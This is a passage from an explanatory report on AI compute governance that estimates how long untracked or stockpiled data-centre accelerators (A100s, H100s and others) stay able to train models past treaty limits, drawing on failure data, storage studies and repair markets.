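# How long stockpiled AI accelerators stay useful for covert training

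## Why the age of hidden chips matters to an AI agreement

Developers train modern AI systems on thousands of specialised data-centre chips, and several proposals for an international agreement on AI would limit that training by tracking the chips. Millions of chips would already exist when any such agreement began, and some would be missing from inspectors' records. The danger these missing chips pose depends partly on how long they stay useful for training. If they become worthless after four years, the verifier (the state or body that checks whether others keep the agreement) mostly has to wait, but chips that last fifteen years could still be useful after the agreement ended.

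### Accelerators and how to count their work

An accelerator is a data-centre chip designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large matrices. Examples include Nvidia's A100 and H100 and Google's TPU. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, distinguishes these chips from gaming hardware mainly by how fast they exchange data. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with other chips, compared with 64 for the RTX 4090, a consumer card. This speed matters because developers split the training of a large model across many chips, which must constantly exchange large matrices.

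Accelerators that share an architecture form a generation. Nvidia's recent generations are Volta (the V100, from 2017), Ampere (the A100, from 2020), Hopper (the H100 and H200, from 2022) and Blackwell (the B200, announced in 2024).

The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, or FLOP. Four quantities give the total:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

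Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips are idle while data arrives from memory or from other chips.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets two main limits on training. It would require approval and monitoring above 10²² FLOP and ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. The paper estimates that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach the first limit and two years to reach the second. This assumes 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 50% utilisation, described as realistic but on the optimistic side. By comparison, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

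The formula has no term for a chip's age. An older accelerator has a lower peak speed, but its owner can make up the difference by using more chips or running them for longer.

Analysts add up chips of different generations by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed at a stated precision. Scher and colleagues set the unit at 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion, so one A100 is a little under a third of an H100-equivalent, and about 51 A100s match 16 H100s. The match is rough because the A100 has no 8-bit format for training. Those 51 chips would need about two weeks for the 10²² FLOP that 16 H100s perform in one week using 8-bit numbers. Memory also differs between generations, but Scher and colleagues judge that it matters less than speed.

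### Why agreements count chips

Chips are harder to move across a border unnoticed than datasets or algorithms, which can be carried on a disk. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives the standard reasons for building controls around chips: advanced training needs many of them, large numbers are detectable, they are easy to count, and few companies can make them. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, likewise starts from the premise that frontier AI requires computing power.

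Inspectors need to know how chips are used as well as where they are. Shavit points out that nobody can tell from outside a data centre whether the model being trained there is harmless, because harmful and harmless models run on the same hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors check that the declared uses of computing power are what the owner claims, and they check that there are no undeclared uses, which includes making sure that nobody holds a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. The owner's cooperation can help with the first task, because the owner has given inspectors access. Old chips are relevant to the second, since they could be part of a hidden stockpile.

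There is some dispute over whether a verifier should list data centres or chips. The largest data centres are easy to spot, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues for tracking the chips themselves, from the factory through every resale, because a site with 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 megawatts and would not stand out. However, a list of chips would miss any made before tracking began that earlier records don't cover.

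### Where a hidden stock could come from

A hidden stock is a set of accelerators, held by a state or company, that the verifier does not know about or cannot locate. Broadly, it has two sources.

One source of hidden chips is the stock that manufacturers sold before tracking began. Shavit wrote in 2023 that buyers already had hundreds of thousands of accelerators, many without the security features his scheme needs, and that governments might be unable to find some of them. The stock has grown since. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues against delay because the stock will keep growing as long as new chips ship without such features. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip monitoring mechanisms, and about four more years before they are widespread. On that schedule, the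 "old chips" of a future agreement would include Hopper and Blackwell parts that are still on sale or in heavy use today. Chips without monitoring features are not necessarily hidden, because inspectors can visit them if they know where the chips are.

The other source is chips that went missing from the records. The United States restricts the export of advanced accelerators to China, but smugglers have evaded the rules. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that gathers data on AI hardware, estimates with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China this way through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the computing power in China. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of them, and the rest are inferred to have been smuggled without detection. These figures show how inaccurate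 export records can be, but not the size of a hidden stock in the sense used here, because a Chinese government that joined an agreement could still declare the chips.

In Plan A, a scenario published by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, the United States and China jointly control AI development. According to *Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the group estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and it plans on the assumption that the other 1.5% are being used in secret. This is a forecast for an imagined search, so it is unlikely to be accurate to a tenth of a percent. But even a small percentage of chips can do a lot of training. For every million H100-equivalents in the world, 1.5% is 15,000, which at 16-bit precision and 50% utilisation would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under two days.

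A hidden project could exceed a treaty limit much more easily than it could gain a decisive advantage over a rival, which the AI Futures Project thinks would take more than a decade. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. A verifier therefore needs to know what chips can do even when they are many years old. An A100 from 2020, for example, would be 17 years old in 2037.

### Five lifespans

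People who discuss how long AI chips last often misunderstand one another because "lifespan" can mean at least five things. These definitions can give very different lifespans for the same chip, such as an A100 bought new in 2020.

A chip's **physical life** ends when it permanently fails. A single chip could have failed in 2021 or could last for years more, so the useful figure is the share of a large batch that still works after a given time.

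**Book life** is the number of years over which the owner's accounts spread the purchase price. In an AFP report on the SpaceDaily site, Nvidia defends the industry's usual estimate of four to six years. On that basis, the A100's book value would have reached zero between 2024 and 2026, but this has no effect on the chip itself.

A chip's **economic life** ends when it earns less than it costs to run, or less than a newer chip would earn using the same power and floor space. Critics in the same report, including the investor Michael Burry, give AI chips a realistic life of two or three years. They are referring to recent hardware, but the same figure applied to the A100 would end its economic life in 2022 or 2023. Economic life can also lengthen or shorten after purchase, because it depends on the price of electricity, the demand for computing and the quality of the next generation of chips.

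**Frontier life** is the time during which developers still use a chip generation to train the most capable models. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* that this lasted roughly four years for past generations, which would mean the A100's frontier life ended in about 2024. Frontier life depends on a chip's generation and the competition around it, so a chip that still works perfectly can drop out of frontier training because its owner's rivals have bought something faster.

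The last meaning is the one that matters to an agreement. It is the time during which a stock of chips can still train a model that the agreement forbids, which we can call its covert-training life. A single A100 has almost none, since at 50% utilisation it would need about 200 years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand A100s would need 74 days. That time has not changed since 2020, and it will be the same in 2030 if a thousand still work and can still run together.

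That holds for a limit in FLOP. The calculation changes if the parties care about what a model can do, because algorithmic progress reduces the FLOP needed to reach a given capability each year. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate of a threefold reduction per year. At that rate, if a model takes a thousand A100s 74 days to train this year, an equally capable one would take them about 25 days next year, provided the chips' owner has the better algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the same pressure on controls of every kind, because progress in hardware and software lets developers reach more capabilities with computing power that governments do not oversee. A fixed stock of chips can therefore train more capable models as it ages, even though age shortens the chips' useful life in other ways.

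For the A100, released in 2020, the five answers are an unknown date, 2024 to 2026, perhaps 2023, about 2024, and a date that depends on how many other chips are alongside it.

### The argument for discounting old chips

To discount an accelerator, in what follows, is to count it for less than its H100-equivalent, or for nothing, when judging whether a party has kept the agreement. The case for doing so with older generations has four premises:

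1. Old accelerators fail within a few years; they run hot, and the AFP report cites a failure rate of 9% a year from a study by Meta.
2. The survivors are not worth running, because newer chips do much more with the same power and space.
3. They cannot train the models that matter, since developers do that work on newer generations.
4. Their share of the world's computing power becomes negligible, as total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 by Epoch AI's count.

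Verifiers, the argument concludes, may therefore discount them and spend their effort on new chips.

Others have already made parts of the argument that hidden chips matter less as they age. Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that older untracked chips might gradually matter less as hardware improves, and Scher and colleagues respond to critics who expect new production to far exceed the existing stock. Searching for old hardware is slow and intrusive. If verifiers could safely skip it, an agreement would be cheaper to police and probably easier to negotiate.

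The premises do not all have to be true for the conclusion to follow. If every chip failed within five years, it would not matter what older chips could train. Weaker versions of the premises might also be enough in combination, since a stock that has lost half its chips, and whose owner has trouble running the rest, is a smaller worry than the original purchase. But the conclusion is about covert-training life, the time in which a hidden stock could train something forbidden, and evidence about a different lifespan cannot simply be substituted. Failure rates are evidence about physical life, rental prices about economic life, and the habits of leading developers about frontier life. The share of world capacity is not a lifespan at all. Each premise therefore needs two checks: whether it is true of real accelerators, and whether, if true, it shortens covert-training life.

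## How often accelerators fail in use

The first premise of the case for discounting is that old accelerators fail within a few years, and the supporting figure is the 9% a year in the AFP report. Simple arithmetic on Meta's published log of Llama 3 training gives the same figure. But the log lists why training stopped and doesn't give the number of chips Meta had to throw away. Many other published "failure rates" also omit this number.

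### Four things that people call a failure

Most of the data concern GPUs (graphics processing units), the kind of accelerator that Nvidia sells. The mildest problem a GPU can have is an error, such as a flipped bit in its memory. The chip corrects a single wrong bit automatically. It can detect two wrong bits together but not correct them. Recent Nvidia chips respond to such a double-bit error by replacing the faulty row of memory with a spare (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*).

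An interruption is more serious because it stops the whole training job. The chips work in step, so one fault can halt thousands of them, even if the fault is not in a chip. According to an estimate cited in *MCCL* (2026), a paper on networking software for large clusters, a failed cable between a server and a network switch would probably interrupt a cluster of 100,000 GPUs within the first half hour, even if each cable lasted five years on average. Engineers also stop jobs on purpose. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) counts 9,582 manual interruptions in three months, mainly to change the code or test new settings.

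Only permanent failures shrink a stockpile. A repairable fault takes a GPU out of service until somebody resets or repairs it. Cui and colleagues describe one on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, that kept a server out of use for 23 hours and ended with a reboot.

Confusing these events can make losses look far larger than they are. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a figure from Meta of 7.9 hours for the mean time to failure of a job on 1,024 GPUs. That is one interruption for every 8,100 hours of GPU time, or slightly more than one per GPU per year. If each interruption had destroyed a GPU, Meta would have had to replace the equivalent of its entire fleet every year. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month. If all those failures were permanent, they would remove between a fifth and almost half of a fleet in a year, but many of the cases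 went to the vendor for repair.

Whether a fault can be repaired depends partly on who owns the card. A card that the manufacturer would repair for a cloud company may be permanently unusable for an owner without access to repairs or spare parts.

### From a failure rate to a surviving share

The hazard rate, written h, is the rate at which the accelerators still working fail for good, per year. The survival fraction, S(t), is the share of the original stock still working after t years. If the hazard is constant, then

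S(t) = exp(−ht)

With a hazard of 9% a year, S(5) = exp(−0.45), so 64% of the chips still work after five years. The loss is 36%, less than five times 9%, because each year's 9% applies only to the chips that remain.

| Constant hazard | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 8 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 91% | 86% | 79% | 74% |
| 9% a year | 76% | 64% | 49% | 41% |
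| 25% a year | 47% | 29% | 14% | 8% |

A stockpile halves in about 23 years at the lowest of these rates, just under eight years at the middle one, and less than three at the highest.

Real hazards vary with age. Engineers often describe them with a "bathtub curve", which starts high because some units have manufacturing defects, drops to a long flat stretch once those units have failed, and climbs again as the rest wear out. The survival formula then needs the hazard added up over the whole period:

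S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

New clusters are unreliable. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes training on newly introduced accelerators, reports frequent disruptions, each requiring several steps to restore the server. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) reports that the hardware failure rate on a cluster of thousands of GPUs fell from an initial 2% a day to 0.1%. If failures at the initial rate had been permanent, half the cluster would have been lost in five weeks. Part of the improvement came from engineers fixing recurring problems and excluding bad machines, so the falling rate only loosely reflects defective chips dying off.

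The rise in failures as hardware wears out (the right-hand side of the bathtub curve) matters more for an agreement that could last decades. Suppose a fleet has a hazard of 0.3% a year for three years and 23% a year from then on. After five years 63% of it survives, almost the same as with a constant hazard of 9% a year. After ten years only 20% survives, compared with 41% at the constant hazard. We can't tell from a short record of a new fleet which of these patterns it will follow.

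### What wears an accelerator out

Several different processes age a chip and the parts around it, and heat speeds up most of them.

Inside the chip, the main worry is electromigration. Current flowing through very thin metal wires gradually pushes the metal atoms along, until a gap opens or two wires touch. The standard estimate of a wire's life is Black's equation:

life ∝ j⁻ⁿ × exp(E/kT)

Here j is the current per unit of cross-sectional area, n is usually between 1 and 2, E is the energy an atom needs to move, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. If E is 0.9 electronvolts, a typical value for copper wiring, a wire at 85 °C lasts less than half as long as one at 75 °C. Heavy use raises both the current and the temperature.

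An aged chip may keep running but give wrong answers. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) lists ageing silicon among the causes of "silent data corruption", which can degrade a model without any error message. Google built self-testing circuits into Ironwood, its 2025 TPU, to catch such chips, whereas earlier TPUs relied on software checks. Other worn parts only slow down, but one slow GPU can hold back thousands.

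A chip and its board expand by different amounts as they warm, so repeated heating and cooling can crack the solder joints between them. This is why the graphics analyst Jon Peddie, quoted in GIXtools' *Do data center CPUs have shorter lifespans?*, thinks switching a machine on and off does more damage than leaving it on. Power use also varies during training. In the Llama 3 run, tens of thousands of GPUs sometimes raised or lowered their power use together as they waited for one another.

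Memory wears out gradually, because a chip can replace faulty rows with spares until a section of its memory has none left. Cooling parts such as fans, pumps and the material that carries heat out of the chip can be replaced, but a chip runs hotter and ages faster when its cooling is failing.

### The 9% figure and other recent data

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. The job stopped 466 times, of which 47 were planned. Meta attributed 148 of the 419 unexpected interruptions to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' main memory, which makes 220. The rest came from software bugs, network cables, maintenance and a range of smaller causes. The yearly rate is

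(220 / 16,384) × (365 / 54) ≈ 9%

The 220 faults leave out 48 interruptions from other parts of the GPU, such as its on-chip memory and control processor. Including them raises the figure to 11%. Reading either percentage as a hazard rate assumes that every fault was fatal. Many probably weren't, because a reset or a spare row of memory often fixes such problems. Both percentages are therefore high estimates of permanent loss during those 54 days. They are upper bounds for later years only if wear doesn't make the chips fail more often, and Meta's H100s were still fairly new.

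Newer data suggest that the mix of faults can change quickly. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports on a recurring job with about 32,000 GPUs. GPU memory faults caused 155 interruptions and faulty GPU computation caused 50. Faulty computation had once been the leading cause, but engineers addressed particular faults and became quicker to isolate faulty GPUs. Removing a suspect GPU reduces interruptions but doesn't make that GPU last longer, so a drop in interruptions is weak evidence that the chips last longer.

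*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers a longer period and an older generation of GPU. It analyses 11 months of work on 24,000 A100s in Meta's research clusters, spanning 4 million jobs and more than 150 million GPU-hours. Automatic checks ran every five minutes, and any server that failed one was taken out of service until technicians had fixed it. The study focuses mainly on failed jobs, and it cautions that their causes are hard to identify. For example, a fully functional GPU may log a timeout while waiting for others. The 150 million GPU-hours are more than three quarters of the maximum that 24,000 GPUs could have delivered in that time. This isn't a survival rate, because Meta may have replaced some GPUs along the way, but it shows that the clusters did most of their potential work despite frequent faults.

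Cui and colleagues counted errors on 1,168 GPUs in Delta, a mixture of A100s, H100s and the less powerful A40s, over 855 days up to May 2024. The average GPU server was available 99.5% of the time. Memory was more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU hardware, which is hard to reconcile with the large number of memory faults in the two big training jobs. Part of the difference may be because those jobs used a newer type of memory and Delta's A100s were busy only about half the time.

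Hopper chips may also be less robust than Ampere ones. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a finding that memory errors are 3.2 times as frequent on an H100 as on an A100. More errors don't necessarily mean more permanent failures, but the finding is a reason to be cautious about applying the A100's record to its successors.

### Titan, a fleet followed to the end

The best evidence on ageing comes from Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran from 2012 to 2019. It had 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs, which are several generations older than the A100. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analysed the GPUs' lifetimes with the statistical methods that medical researchers use for patient survival.

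Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that for more than two years Titan had about one failure a week, rather than the projected one a day. That is equivalent to 0.3% of its installed GPUs a year. Failures began to increase in July 2015. At the peak, after three and a half years in service, Titan was losing an average of 12 single-GPU servers a day, an annual rate of 23%.

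Oak Ridge National Laboratory traces the failures to silver sulfide corrosion in a resistor on the circuit board, not to the GPU chips themselves. Technicians couldn't easily repair the resistor, so they had to replace the whole module, which Nvidia no longer made. Even so, the laboratory had obtained and installed 9,500 replacements by July 2017.

*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reanalyses failure data on the 19,319 GPUs that entered service before 2016. Of these, 22% failed: 3,093 had double-bit errors and 1,127 lost contact with their host computer. The other 78% did not all last until the end, because the laboratory removed many GPUs as a precaution before they could fail. Survival analysis accounts for these removals by comparing the number of failures at each age with the number of GPUs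 still under observation at that age.

*GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* covers more than 100,000 years of GPU operation. The average failure rate was about 4% a year, even with a defective resistor on the boards, because few of the later replacements failed. The rate would have been higher if the laboratory had left the worst GPUs in place. Nvidia selected those GPUs with a model based on age, position and exposure to heat. At the peak, the model was over 90% accurate in predicting which GPUs would fail.

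Heat had a large effect. Cold air entered Titan's cabinets at the bottom, and GPUs near the top failed sooner. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke reads the published survival curves as showing that more than 95% of GPUs in the lowest and coolest of each cabinet's three cages survived for three years. After six years, survival in that cage was above 90% in the best positions and just over 60% in the worst. These figures correspond to constant failure rates of about 2% and 8% a year for the same model of GPU.

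Titan does not fit the bathtub curve well, because its failures rose steeply in the middle of its life. Min and colleagues find two separate peaks in the double-bit errors, possibly with different causes. The trouble came from a cheap component that nobody had worried about. A hidden stock of one model, bought at one time, could have a similar flaw and lose a large share of its chips within a year or two, but a verifier cannot know in advance whether it will.

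### "Three years at most"

In October 2024, Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reported a much more pessimistic estimate from an unnamed architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company. The architect reportedly expected data-centre GPUs to last one or two years, and three at most, at the 60–70% utilisation common among cloud companies. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* repeats the claim and adds that GPUs under lighter use last five years at most.

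Goedecke traced the quotation to a post by Tech Fund, an anonymous investor on social media. He thinks it came from one of the paid interviews that investment researchers conduct with industry insiders, who have an incentive to sound confident. In the original wording, the architect says "I think" and gives no failure counts. Google rejected the remarks as inaccurate, in a statement that GIXtools reproduces.

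The claim also fits badly with the data. If only one GPU in twenty still works after three years, the failure rate among surviving GPUs averages about 100% a year. At a constant rate, Meta would have lost around 2,400 GPUs during the 54 days of its Llama 3 log, but the log lists 268 GPU problems of all kinds. A wave of failures from wear in the second or third year would not appear in such a short log. It would have appeared on Titan, but nearly all the well-cooled GPUs there were still working after three years.

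Several owners report long lives for more recent hardware. Google says it has eight-year-old TPUs in production at "100% utilization", according to Goedecke. That age would fit the TPU v2, from 2017, or the v3, from 2018. In February 2026 the head of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, said the company had never retired an A100 server. Goedecke also mentions an anonymous commenter whose university cluster had lost less than 20% of its GPUs in six years, which implies a hazard below 4% a year.

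These accounts suffer from survivorship bias. Google's old TPUs are the ones that didn't fail, and we can't calculate the share that did without knowing how many it installed. At a hazard of 9% a year, about half would remain after eight years. Even at 25%, 14% would remain, and all of them could be running at full utilisation. The AWS statement has a similar weakness, since a server can stay in service while technicians replace its GPUs. Goedecke himself points out that AWS might have a reserve of unused A100s. The old TPUs do refute a fixed limit of three years, since even one chip that runs for eight years is a counterexample.

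It's also uncertain how well the lifetimes of old chips predict those of new ones. An Ironwood chip has about 3.4 times the design power of a TPU v2, based on Jouppi and colleagues' figures for whole TPU systems. Better cooling can offset the extra heat, and Google has liquid-cooled its training TPUs since the v3. But no fleet of Hopper or Blackwell chips is eight years old yet.

Publication bias may work in the other direction. Researchers studied Titan so closely partly because its GPUs had started to fail in large numbers, and a fleet with few failures is less likely to be written about. On balance, a permanent loss of 2–9% a year seems plausible for reasonably cooled accelerators over about their first six years. Rates near 25% have occurred, but on Titan a specific defect caused them. There is very little evidence on failure rates beyond eight years.

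### How much failures reduce a hidden stock

A careful data-centre operator plans for a high failure rate, but a careful verifier has to assume a low one, because the danger comes from chips that still work. The cautious choice for verification is therefore the 3% row of the survival table, in which three quarters of a stock still works after ten years.

A large stock remains dangerous even at much higher failure rates. The 15,000 untraced H100-equivalents in the Plan A example could reach the draft treaty's upper limit in under two days. After ten years at a failure rate of 9% a year, about 6,100 would be left and would need four days. At 25% a year, about 1,200 would be left and would need 19 days.

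Ageing chips also interrupt jobs more often. By Zimmer and colleagues' figures, a job on 4,000 of Titan's old GPUs would have run for 11 hours between failures, compared with 57 hours on replacements. An interruption mostly wastes time, because developers regularly save a run's state and can restart from the last saved copy. Meta kept more than 90% of its Llama 3 training time productive despite an unexpected stop about every three hours. Less well-prepared teams have lost far more time. *ReviveMoE* cites a figure of 56% for the share of training time lost to failures on OPT-175B, an earlier Meta model. Even a loss that large would only roughly double a run's length.

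Failures do constrain very small stocks. If a chip's annual hazard h is constant, its average remaining life at any age is 1/h, which is 11 years at 9% and four years at 25%. Reaching the treaty's upper limit takes about 200 A100-years, so a stock of about 50 A100s at 25%, or about 18 at 9%, would on average just reach it before the last chip failed. Either stock would take decades to do so. Any much larger stock could reach the limit before all its chips failed.

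## Chips in storage, spare parts and software support

The failure rates given so far come from chips in regular use, mostly by companies that can get support from the manufacturer. A hidden stock might spend years switched off, and its owner might have to run it without official repairs or new software. Storage should make the stock last longer than the survival table suggests, but the lack of support should make it harder to run.

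### What ages when the power is off

Electromigration, the main wear process inside a chip, requires an electric current. An unpowered chip carries no current, so Black's equation for electromigration failure sets no limit on the life of its wires. Its solder joints also avoid the repeated heating and cooling that come with use.

Chemical processes continue without current, but they slow down as the temperature falls. The Arrhenius relation, which also supplies the temperature term in Black's equation, describes by how much:

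rate ∝ exp(−E/kT)

Here E is the energy needed to set the reaction off, and k and T are again Boltzmann's constant and the absolute temperature. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, a common assumption for electronic parts, a reaction runs about 50 times more slowly in a storeroom at 25 °C than in a chip working at 75 °C. At 0.5 electronvolts the factor is about 16, and at 0.9 it is about 150. *Reliability Considerations for the Operation of Large Accelerator User Facilities* (2016), which is about particle accelerators, quotes a simpler rule from manufacturers that expected life halves with every extra 10 °C. By that rule, a chip ages 32 times more slowly in the storeroom.

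Moisture can do more damage to a chip that is switched off, because a running chip dries itself. Fifty years in storage could therefore do more harm than one year of use. *Failure Analysis for the Dual Input Quad NAND Gate CD4011* (Sorensen, 2004) explains that water vapour passes quite quickly through the plastic around a chip, and that the heat of normal use drives it out again. In a stored chip the moisture stays. Besides moisture, corrosion needs two different metals in contact and some contamination, such as chlorine, according to *Commercial Plastic Encapsulated Microcircuits for Naval Aviation Applications* (Casasnovas and White, 1997). The metals are present in most plastic-packaged chips, but modern packaging plastics contain very little contamination.

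Electronic devices age in some ways however well they are stored. SAE International's *Long Term Storage of Electronic Devices* (2017), an industry standard, lists three examples: tin whiskers (fine metal hairs that grow out of tin plating and can cause short circuits), the slow mixing of plated layers, and the growth of new compounds where two metals meet.

The parts around the chip age as well. *A Review of Techniques for Ageing Detection and Monitoring on Embedded Systems* (2023) notes that ageing capacitors and inductors disturb the circuits that regulate voltage. Electrolytic capacitors, which are common in power supplies, contain a liquid that gradually dries out. The thermal paste between a chip and its cooler can also dry out, and the metal contacts in connectors can tarnish. Technicians can clean or replace most of these parts for much less than the price of an accelerator. Titan's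 corroded resistors were an expensive exception. Sulfur in the air causes that kind of corrosion, so the same resistor might also corrode on a stored board.

### What storage tests have found

For many years the electronics industry assumed that chips had a short shelf life. Until 1995 the US military required a new electrical test for chips more than three years old. Madsen (2008), in *Component Reliability After Long Term Storage*, reports that companies sent many chips for recycling every year only because the chips had spent two years on a shelf.

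Tests have not supported such short limits. *Long Term Storage Evaluation of Semiconductor Devices*, by Smith, Lange and colleagues, examined 56 batches of chips that Texas Instruments had stored in warehouses for 10 to 21 years, below 30 °C and below 80% humidity. The study found nothing that would compromise the chips' circuits, and the company announced in 2021 that it would drop its limits on storage time. JEDEC, the semiconductor industry's standards body, has published recommendations for long-term storage since 2011, but the test results come from manufacturers and military laboratories.

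Texas Instruments sells the chips it stores, so it benefits from a favourable result. In the test that Smith and colleagues describe in most detail, all of the roughly 480 chips sampled still took solder properly. That matters to a factory mounting old chips on new boards, but it also has limited relevance to accelerators, which leave the factory already on their boards.

Worse storage conditions caused some failures. Sorensen describes 1,200 simple logic chips that spent four and a half years unpowered in missile containers at US Army bases and on a supply ship. Eight failed, an average of about 0.15% a year, and seven of those had been on the ship, where the air was probably hotter or damper. Corrosion had damaged the small aluminium pads that connect the chip to its wires.

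Casasnovas and White examined 92 chips with an average age of about 16 years, stored without temperature or humidity control. Only two had corroded, both 28 years old. In electrical tests, 17 of 70 chips failed, but nobody knew whether those 17 had ever worked, and nine had a manufacturing fault that could explain the result. McCluskey, Hakim and colleagues drew on five studies in *Reliability assessment of electronic components exposed to long-term non-operating conditions* (1998) and concluded that plastic-packaged chips survived long storage regardless of the conditions. The failures on the supply ship suggest that conditions do matter, at least for some designs.

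People in the electronics trade are less optimistic. An article on I-Connect007, an electronics news site, warns that most parts are at risk after a few years in storage unless they get special care, mainly being kept dry. Longer studies are under way, including a planned 30-year study of transistors and diodes for nuclear weapons. Mobility Engineering's *Studies Look at Long-Term Aging of Electronics in Nuclear Weapons* reports no significant change after the first eight years, but the researchers had not expected any so early.

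There appears to be no public study of accelerators stored for many years. The chips in these tests were far simpler. The largest in the Texas Instruments sample had 104 connections, while an H100 has 80 billion transistors, shares its package with stacks of memory and sits on a board with many other parts. If each of 100 parts on such a board had the 0.7% chance of failure that Sorensen found over four and a half years, about half of all boards would contain at least one dead part. This calculation probably overstates the problem, because failures cluster in damp places and a technician can often replace a small part. But it shows that we can't predict how long a whole server will keep from good results for single chips.

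Guidance exists for storing complete boards. SAE International's *Long-Term Storage (LTS) of Electronic Devices* (2025) covers electronic assemblies, and BSI's *Electronic components. Long term storage of electronic semiconductor devices. Special cases* emphasizes memory. Both describe proper storage conditions and practices, but neither reports how many boards survived.

### Repairs and pooled parts

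Once stockpiled chips are in use, their owner can replace dead ones with working chips from other broken servers. This makes a large difference because accelerators usually come in servers of eight, and training software works best when all eight are available.

Suppose 9% of the chips in a stock have died at random. The chance that all eight chips in a given server still work is

0.91⁸ ≈ 0.47

so only 47% of the servers are complete. In a stock of 1,000 servers, that leaves about 3,500 working chips in machines with at least one dead neighbour. If technicians regroup the survivors, they can fill 910 servers. The gap widens as more chips fail:

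| Chips still working | Complete servers without swapping | Complete servers after regrouping |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 78% | 97% |
| 91% | 47% | 91% |
| 74% | 9% | 74% |
| 64% | 3% | 64% |

The last row corresponds to five years at a hazard of 9% a year. By then, the stock would have almost no complete servers without pooling, but pooling would preserve nearly two thirds of its original capacity. A verifier should therefore assume that a competent owner can use nearly all the surviving chips.

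The middle column is too low for most real stocks. Failures on Titan were concentrated in the hottest positions, and such clustering leaves more servers with no dead chips. Software can also make some use of a server with seven working chips. The right-hand column may be too high for newer hardware, because technicians can regroup only the units they can separate. In Nvidia's GB200 systems, two Blackwell chips share a board with a processor. If one dead chip made the whole board useless, 9% of chips dead would leave 0.91², or 83%, of the boards usable.

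Owners may also be able to get failed chips repaired without the manufacturer. Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted chips in China, but BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, found about a dozen small companies repairing them, mostly H100s and A100s. One company said it repaired up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month, at $1,400 to $2,800 each, and tested them in a room with space for 256 servers. Another repaired up to 200 a month for about 10% of the original price. The companies diagnosed faults in memory and circuit boards, repaired fans and replaced broken parts.

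At that rate the larger company could process 6,000 chips a year. If the 15,000 untraced H100-equivalents in the Plan A example were all H100s, about 1,300 would fail in the first year at a hazard of 9%. The report doesn't give what share of repairs succeed or how long the repaired chips last. Nvidia told Reuters that using restricted products without its approved support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", but it has a commercial reason to say so, and customers are evidently paying for unapproved repairs.

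Industry sources in the same report say a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. This implies a repair rate much higher than the 2–9% a year that seems plausible for permanent loss. Both rates could be right if most repairs succeed, though people who sell repairs may also exaggerate the need for them. Verifiers can also use a repair company's customers and workload as evidence of chips that are missing from export records.

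A cluster can stop even when its accelerators work, because a broken network switch can cut off every server connected to it, and a server can't run without power or cooling. Power supplies, pumps and fans have many other buyers, so an agreement on AI chips would do little to make them scarce. Fast network switches are more specialised, and the switches that connect the eight chips inside a server are harder still to replace, because Nvidia designs them for a particular generation. An owner who couldn't get new ones would have to take them from other servers, so the supply of spares would shrink along with the stock.

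### When software support ends

An Nvidia accelerator depends on two layers of Nvidia software. The driver lets the operating system control the chip, and the CUDA toolkit lets programmers build applications for it. Most AI developers use both through a library such as PyTorch.

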